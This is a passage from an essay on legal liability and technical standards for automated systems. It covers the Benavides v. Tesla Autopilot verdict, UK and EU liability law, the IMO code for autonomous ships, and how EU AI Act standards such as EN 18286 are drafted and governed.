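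All these participants read short descriptions and answered immediately. A jury spends weeks hearing experts and seeing internal documents, and it decides damages as well as blame.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver assistance on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

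McGee had done a great deal wrong. He was using Autopilot on a two-lane road, although Tesla's instructions told drivers to use it only on divided highways without cross traffic. He was also pressing the accelerator and driving well over the speed limit. But the car had repeatedly detected that he wasn't paying attention. When a driver ignored its warnings, Autopilot switched itself off, which Tesla called a "strikeout". The driver could get it back by putting the car in park and then in drive again. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on that journey, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

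Before the trial, the judge held that a reasonable jury could find the design defective because drivers could switch Autopilot on outside its operational design domain and because it did too little to make sure they were watching the road. In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

The jury set compensation at $129 million. Tesla, with a third of the responsibility, owed about $42.6 million of that, and McGee had already settled with both plaintiffs. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Tesla has said a pre-trial agreement would reduce what it pays.

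Who the victim was mattered as much as the percentages of fault. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing. Tesla had won two earlier trials in California over Autopilot crashes, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

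The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. She found that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the region, and in November was still asking it to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

Part of the appeal is about how to calculate the limit on punitive damages, which Florida generally sets at three times the compensation. The judge applied the limit to the full $129 million in compensation, which allows up to $387 million in punitive damages. Tesla's supporters say it should apply only to Tesla's share of the compensation, which allows about $128 million. If they are right, Tesla's total falls to around $170 million even if the rest of the verdict stands.

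The jury blamed the human more, as we would expect from the experiments, but it also assigned 33% of the blame to the machine's maker. We can't determine from one verdict whether that share was too small.

### Britain protects the person in the driving seat

Juries divide responsibility after a crash, but Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles part of it in advance. If the government authorises a car as self-driving, a company must answer to the regulator for how it drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as dangerous driving or speeding. That person still has other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

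After the car issues a transition demand, the protection lasts until the user takes control or the time allowed for taking over runs out. If a car allows ten seconds and breaks a speed limit in the eighth, the user has committed no offence. A user who still hasn't responded in the twelfth second has a driver's legal responsibilities again, although the car must be able to deal safely with someone who does not respond.

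How fair this is depends on whether ten seconds is long enough to take over. In the illustrative distribution of takeover times used earlier, about 22,000 people in a million would need longer, and they would lose their protection because they were slow. If the car stops safely, there is little to prosecute, so the harsh cases would be those in which both the user and the fallback fail. A regulator can make these cases rarer by requiring a longer period, which is better than asking a court to decide afterwards whether someone was slow or careless.

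The law handles compensation separately. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to find the error in the software first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

The 2024 Act also restricts marketing that could make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself. The plaintiffs in Florida had complained about this kind of marketing, starting with the name "Autopilot". The government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has tested the protection yet.

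### Europe makes defects easier to prove

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. Manufacturers already had to pay for injuries caused by defective products, whether or not they had been careless. The directive makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product, and that courts should consider a product's ability to keep learning when judging whether it was defective. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced later by an update under its control.

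The larger change concerns evidence. A person hurt by a machine rarely knows what its software did. If they can show a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose it, if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It must also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

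The directive covers products, not the conduct of the people who use them, so it mostly does not apply to a surgeon who wrongly accepts an AI system's output. National negligence law still governs that conduct. The Commission proposed common rules to help people bring such claims over AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### What following a standard is worth in court

Manufacturers often argue that they followed the accepted standard. Courts usually treat this as evidence of care and rarely as a complete answer.

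American lawyers trace the principle to *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. Working radios would have brought the tugs the weather forecast, but most tug owners did not supply radios. The appeals court held the owners of the two tugs liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. If following common practice were a full defence, an industry could avoid liability by agreeing to do very little.

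In product liability law, breaking a safety rule tends to count for more than following one. Under the American Law Institute's widely used summary of that law, a product that violates an applicable safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk the regulation was meant to reduce, while a product that complies may still be defective. Under the European directive, too, breaking a mandatory requirement creates a presumption of defect, but complying creates no presumption of safety. A manufacturer escapes liability if the law compelled the defect, but this defence doesn't cover following a voluntary standard, which compels nothing. The presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard concerns safety law, so it does not bind a court deciding on compensation.

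Some places give compliance more weight. Florida presumes that a product is not defective if it met government safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm at issue, though a plaintiff can rebut this. Compliance counts for even more against punitive damages, as another Tesla case shows. Jeremy Banner died in 2019 when his car drove under a lorry crossing the road, about ten seconds after he switched on Autopilot. His estate sought punitive damages, which in Florida require negligence as bad as manslaughter. In *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, Judge Kuntz (2025) refused to allow the claim. The evidence indicated that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met all industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers. The ruling did not decide whether the car was defective or whether the estate should get ordinary compensation.

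About five months later, the federal jury in the same state awarded $200 million in punitive damages over the same driver assistance system. Business groups now want the appeals court to follow the Banner ruling. They argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that meeting industry standards should by itself rule out punitive damages. They also argue that three features the plaintiffs wanted were not customary in 2019: limits on where Autopilot works, a camera to watch the driver, and braking for hazards outside the lane. They say makers who fear such verdicts would leave out driver assistance altogether. Plaintiffs' lawyers reply that liability gives companies a reason to make better products, according to Curley (2026) in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*.

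Compliance with standards is a strong argument against punishment, because a company that met every standard and warned its customers will seldom have shown the contempt for life that manslaughter involves. It is a much weaker argument against a finding of defect. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a car with a driver-facing camera and a hands-free system that worked only on mapped highways, so those two features were uncommon but available, like the radios in 1928. One of the plaintiffs' experts also suggested a simpler remedy, a longer wait after each strikeout, which needs no new technology. Tesla called the suggestion speculative, and it has a fair point about cause, since McGee had his foot on the accelerator.

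### The IMO code and the question it leaves open

The IMO's MASS Code makes a human master responsible for each ship's safe operation but does not settle legal liability, such as who pays after a collision. Leite Neves da Luz draws this distinction in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*.

Suppose an uncrewed ship loses its connection and hits a fishing boat while its master is ashore and can do nothing. Under the 1910 international convention on collisions, ships share the loss in proportion to their fault, and each side bears its own loss if the collision was an accident. A court would have to decide whether a software error counts as the ship's fault. Whether the owner can then recover the money from the software company would depend on the court and the contracts between them. A fisherman's family never agreed to the code or to those contracts, and a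 committee of maritime safety experts has no authority to decide what they are owed.

A standards committee also writes its rules before anything has happened. It can require a company to tell its operators about a system's limits, but only a court can determine whether the company did so in a particular case. Countries disagree about who should bear a loss that is nobody's fault, which is a reason to leave that question to their legislatures.

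Gaps in a new code have their own risks, because older law is often written on the assumption that a person acted. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines pollution as something that humans introduce into the sea. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, asks whether a spill caused directly by an autonomous system would count. A court could probably attribute the spill to the people who sent the ship out, much as Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would, but the new code doesn't include such a rule.

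The code can still influence a judgment without mentioning liability. Leite Neves da Luz expects that the way authorities apply it may shape what the industry regards as reasonable, which would matter to a court deciding whether an owner took reasonable care. It is therefore important that people can perform the duties the code sets. The code expects people to be "always" able to take over, and a lawyer for the shipowner could quote that line against a remote operator who was dealing with another ship's alarm at the time. Leite Neves da Luz calls this a "capability gap", where the person has the responsibility but lacks the information, time, authority or means to act on it. A standard that creates such a gap helps to build a moral crumple zone, even if its drafters did not intend it to.

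Records are the best protection against that, and a standard is well suited to requiring them. A log that shows when the alarm sounded, what was on the operator's screen and how many other ships were calling lets a court see whether the operator had a real chance to intervene. Under the code, detailed data should be available for at least 30 days, but under the 1910 convention people generally have two years to bring a claim. After a serious collision the company will know at once to keep the data, but after a near miss, or damage discovered months later, the log may be gone before anyone asks for it.

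## How standards are made and what they can settle

### What came of the IEC's call

The most direct result so far of the IEC's 2020 white paper is IEC Guide 127, a 13-page document published in February 2026.

The guide is mainly for committees that draft standards. It covers systems in which the risks from the machine, the person and the surroundings change independently of each other during work. At the bottling plant in Washington State, the danger changed as soon as a man knelt under the forklift's forks, although the forklift itself had not changed. A committee using the guide would consider what information could reveal such a change, for example a signal from a sensor that detects people close to the forklift.

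Guide 127 supplements Guide 51, mainly on guards and protective devices, so a sensor of this kind would still rank below a truck that cannot restart by itself. IEC committees whose work falls within the guide's scope must follow any sentence in it that contains "shall", while sentences with "should" are advice. The guide excludes medical devices, so it would not apply to the infusion pump described earlier.

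None of the guide's clause titles mentions authority, handover or responsibility. The IEC also left two subjects for the next edition: how to categorise risks, and how to treat different types of user, such as unskilled people, maintenance workers and supervisors. The type of user directly affects who should decide, because a factory may want to let a supervisor restart a robot but let a cleaner only stop it.

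Several companies usually assess the same system, and a related proposal, numbered 65A-1175, addresses this. *Human-machine collaborations Part 1*, a page from the British standards body BSI, describes a planned standard on how the companies that make, install and use a machine should exchange the results of their risk assessments. At the bottling plant, the maker relied on the emergency stop, and the staff knew how often torn plastic set off the alarm. If they had shared this information, somebody might have noticed how often safety depended on the emergency stop.

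The first part would not set requirements for the risk assessments themselves. Later parts might cover ways of reducing risk. BSI still lists the document as a new work proposal, the stage before a committee agrees to develop it.

### How a draft becomes a standard

National standards bodies appoint experts, most of whom work for organisations such as companies, universities and public authorities. A working group of these experts writes a draft and revises it until they broadly agree. The national bodies then comment and vote. At ISO and the IEC, a draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

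ISO usually takes about three years to get from a proposal to a published standard, and the formal stages account for only part of that time. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, gives dates for several drafts. The ballot on ISO/IEC 42105, the guidance on human oversight, ran for 12 weeks, and an earlier-stage consultation on another document ran for 10.

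Dealing with comments can take much longer. In December 2025 the European group writing a risk management standard for AI was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft. At ten minutes each, the requests would take about 67 hours of meetings.

European standards go through a public enquiry and then a formal vote by the national members. Anyone in a member country can comment during the enquiry, even if they don't belong to the national standards body. For a harmonised standard, the European Commission also reviews the finished text before publishing the standard's reference in the Official Journal.

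### Europe's late AI standards

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards in ten areas, including risk management, record keeping and human oversight, with a deadline of 30 April 2025, which they missed.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, attributed the early delays to difficulty agreeing on which new documents to write and what each should cover. By November 2025, according to ETUC, Commission officials attributed the delays mainly to a shortage of technical experts.

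The Commission could have saved time by adopting an existing international standard, and it considered ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing AI within an organisation. It rejected that standard for the AI Act's quality management requirements, partly because "risk" means different things in the two documents. The Joint Research Centre explains that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using the AI, while the Act protects people the AI may harm. A hospital managing risks to its own objectives could rate a missed tumour by the harm to the hospital rather than to the patient.

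In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft had a positive result, the boards would skip the formal vote and hold any comments from the enquiry for the next version.

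The dates for EN 18286, the first of the standards to reach the Official Journal, suggest which measure was likely to save more time.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Commission's request | May 2023 |
| Draft ready for enquiry | October 2025 |
| Enquiry closes | 22 January 2026 |
| Approval stage closes | 11 June 2026 |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 12 July 2026 |
| Reference appears in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 |

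The approval date comes from the standards catalogue iTeh, and the last two come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new rules. Getting from the request to a draft took 29 months, and everything else took about 12. More drafting capacity therefore looks like a sensible remedy, although a small group may miss problems that a larger one would notice.

Skipping the vote is harder to defend. Suppose a trade union points out during the enquiry that a draft on human oversight lets a company give one person any number of screens to watch. If most national members favour the draft, it could be published unchanged, and companies could rely on it until the next version. CEN-CENELEC replied to such worries that the measure was temporary, that working groups would still see the drafts, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. The Commission also promised to check each draft before its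 enquiry. That should catch conflicts with the Act, but Commission officials are less likely than the people who watch the screens to know how many one person can handle.

The delay also affected the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to apply the rules on high-risk AI only once standards and other support were available, which would have let a slow committee delay rules that Parliament and the Council had already passed. But the legislators set fixed dates in the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

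Providers who follow EN 18286, a quality management standard, get a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act, according to a law firm's update, Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), has clauses on roles and authorities within the provider's organisation, staff competence, documents, changes to AI systems and reports of serious incidents.

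EN 18286 changes rather little about how decisions are divided between people and machines, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything". A company could use it to establish which manager approves a software update, but not whether a nurse or a plant operator can take over from the software. Article 14 covers that second question, and the European standard on human oversight is still a draft.

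### Standards as part of the law

Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, yet the EU's Court of Justice treats such standards as part of EU law. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) began with a dispute in Ireland over crushed rock that had swollen and damaged a youth centre. An Irish court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the harmonised standard for the material. The Court held that it could, partly because the Commission requests such standards, monitors their drafting and decides whether to publish their references.

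In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing commercial interests. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them, since people should have free access to the law.

The European Commission reads this ruling narrowly. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. On that reading, the Commission has had to disclose EN 18286 on request since October 2026, but not drafts, agendas or minutes. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, responded in a letter to the Commission's president that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to these documents (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission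 ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

If a court may compare a remote operator's conduct with a standard, the operator should be able to read that standard for free. But the ruling on free access covers only harmonised standards. IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TS 8200 are not harmonised, so their publishers can keep selling them.

### Who sits on the committee

The Ombudsman's inquiry followed a complaint in July 2025 from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards, and wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings.

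The European Commission answered that it held no official statistics, but cited a survey that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. It found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. These groups are very different, and an "independent" may well have industrial clients. Outsiders can't check, because seeing the results requires a login.

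A headcount would be a poor measure of influence in any case. Suppose 45 company experts on a committee each spend ten hours a week on drafting, while 55 other members spend two hours each. The companies have fewer than half the people but supply 450 of the 560 hours, or about 80%, so Corporate Europe Observatory and the Commission could both be right.

EU law gives four organisations a recognised role in speaking for groups that struggle to take part. On average, the EU pays them these amounts a year for all their work on standards, of which AI is only a part:

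| Organisation | Represents | EU funding a year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 |

They have some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group that produced EN 18286, ETUC chairs the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC's experts contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). However, national members cast the votes, and the Commission admits that the four organisations struggle with the long processes and the cost of taking part. The trade unions, whose members include many of the people who will have to watch the machines, receive the smallest grant.

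CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. But their rules restrict working documents to the organisations involved. Under their code of conduct, experts who use information from a meeting that isn't in the official minutes should also not reveal who else attended or whom those people worked for.

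Corporate Europe Observatory suggested applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude companies that build AI systems and much of the expertise. That is a good reason not to ban such experts, but a weak one for not publishing who employs them.

The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration by the Commission, and that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more transparency. She did not rule on whether the CEN and CENELEC committee was balanced, because both are private organisations outside her remit.

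### Value choices inside technical numbers

In the illustrative distribution of takeover times used earlier, a car that waits about 8 seconds gives 95% of drivers enough time to respond. Engineers can measure the distribution, but a committee that writes "8 seconds" into a standard has also decided, though the number alone doesn't show it, that leaving one driver in 20 to the fallback is acceptable.

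Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to leaving such choices to standards bodies in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They expected CEN and CENELEC to end up writing the real rules, although these bodies had little experience with fundamental rights and gave the public little say. When the European Ombudsman opened her inquiry, she likewise observed that the two organisations would face "broader discretionary choices" about how people should design and use high-risk AI.

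In *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt describe three ways a standards committee could handle the hard questions. It could answer them itself, without a democratic mandate. It could write down whatever people already agree on, which would leave the disputed questions to the companies that develop or use the AI. They prefer the third option, in which standards require minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, so that people with more legitimacy can decide locally.

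This would work better in a hospital than on the road. Doctors and patient representatives could look at a mammography program's test results and decide how many missed cancers they would accept in return for fewer false alarms. Drivers can't each negotiate a waiting time for their car, and a cyclist beside it has no say, so somebody has to choose one number for everyone.

There is still a good case for involving technical committees. A parliament could not sensibly write alarm limits for every kind of infusion pump, and the people who know how pumps fail mostly work for companies that make or use them. Harmonised standards are also under some public control. The Commission can refuse to publish a standard's reference, and the European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards. If a standard falls short, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", although it told the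 Ombudsman that it had no plans to.

Public authorities could decide what share of drivers a car must wait for and leave a committee to work out how to measure it. Governments already set some time limits directly, such as the ten seconds in UN Regulation 157. Where nobody has given the committee a target, it could at least publish the percentage behind each time limit so that outsiders can object.

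### What each tool can settle

A standard can contain several kinds of clause, and each settles a different part of the question of who decides.

| Tool | Can settle | Cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | When a handover begins and ends, and who has control in between | Whether the person was able to take over |
| Required process | That someone compares ways of dividing the decisions and records the reasons | Whether they choose a good one |
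| Numeric limits | How long the machine must keep going after it asks for help | How many late responses people should tolerate |
| Test methods | Whether enough people take over correctly under the test conditions | How they behave after months without an incident |
| Records | Who or what had control at each moment, and what the person could see | Who deserves blame or must pay |
| Competence requirements | Who may overrule the machine | Whether that person has time to do so on a busy shift |

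Terms matter because a time limit is useless unless the standard defines when the handover begins. The approved UN text on automated driving does not clearly define this. Required processes are the easiest to satisfy on paper, because a company can compare three ways of dividing a task, record its reasons carefully and still pick the cheapest.

Harmonised standards are more constrained than other standards. The Commission reviews them against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC, which favours clear wording and reproducible tests. According to the checklist, requirements should apply to the design and properties of a product, not to a company's competence or resources. That makes sense for a guard rail, but it leaves out the people human oversight depends on, and a stop button protects nobody unless someone competent is near it. EN 18286 does have a clause on competence, but it supports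 Article 17, which is about how a provider organises its work. The competence of the people who oversee an AI system in use depends mainly on Article 26, which applies to the organisations that use the system.

The Joint Research Centre adds that a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. It accepts that a general standard probably can't list the right oversight measures for every AI system. Instead, it wants standards to specify how providers choose measures and test whether those measures work, with real people where necessary.

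### One clause, rewritten

Under the IMO's code for autonomous ships, people should have "ample time and sufficient information" to take control. A committee writing a standard to support the code might begin with this draft:

*Remote operators shall have ample time and sufficient information to take control of the ship.*

An inspector could hardly ever prove that a company had broken it. The version below uses all six tools, with invented numbers:

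1. **Terms.** A takeover begins when the ship's request sounds at the operator's desk. It ends when the operator presses Confirm and the ship acknowledges this. The navigation system keeps control until then.
2. **Process.** For each route, the company shall list the foreseeable events that require a takeover and work out how early the ship can detect them.
3. **Limit.** The ship shall sound its request at least ten minutes before it reaches conditions it cannot handle. If it detects them later than that, it shall enter a fallback state without waiting for the operator.
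4. **Test.** During ordinary watches in a simulator, 59 operators shall each receive one request without warning. All 59 shall complete the takeover within ten minutes. Before pressing Confirm, each shall correctly state the reason for the request and the nearest danger.
5. **Records.** The log shall show when each request sounded, what was on the operator's screens, and who or what had control. The company shall keep it for two years.
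6. **Competence.** Only people who have completed an unannounced takeover of that type of ship in the past six months may be on duty.

An inspector could now find a breach of any of these. The test is included because 59 successes without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of operators would succeed. A company with eight operators could not run it alone, because the same people would soon learn to expect the request if they were tested repeatedly. The maker of the navigation system or a group of shipping companies would have to run it instead.

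The new version has its own weaknesses. A ship could comply with the limit by sounding a request at every slight doubt, and operators would start to ignore the requests, so the committee should also limit unnecessary ones. The clause also doesn't stop a company from giving one operator ten ships, and the test would show the effect of this only if the operators in the simulator also looked after ten ships.

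The 95% is a value choice, like the share of drivers a car waits for, and the committee should state that choice beside the test. The ten-minute limit should be based on evidence, which may not exist yet. If it doesn't, the committee could publish the terms, the test and the record-keeping requirements first, then set the time limit in the next edition, once there are logs of how long operators take on real voyages.
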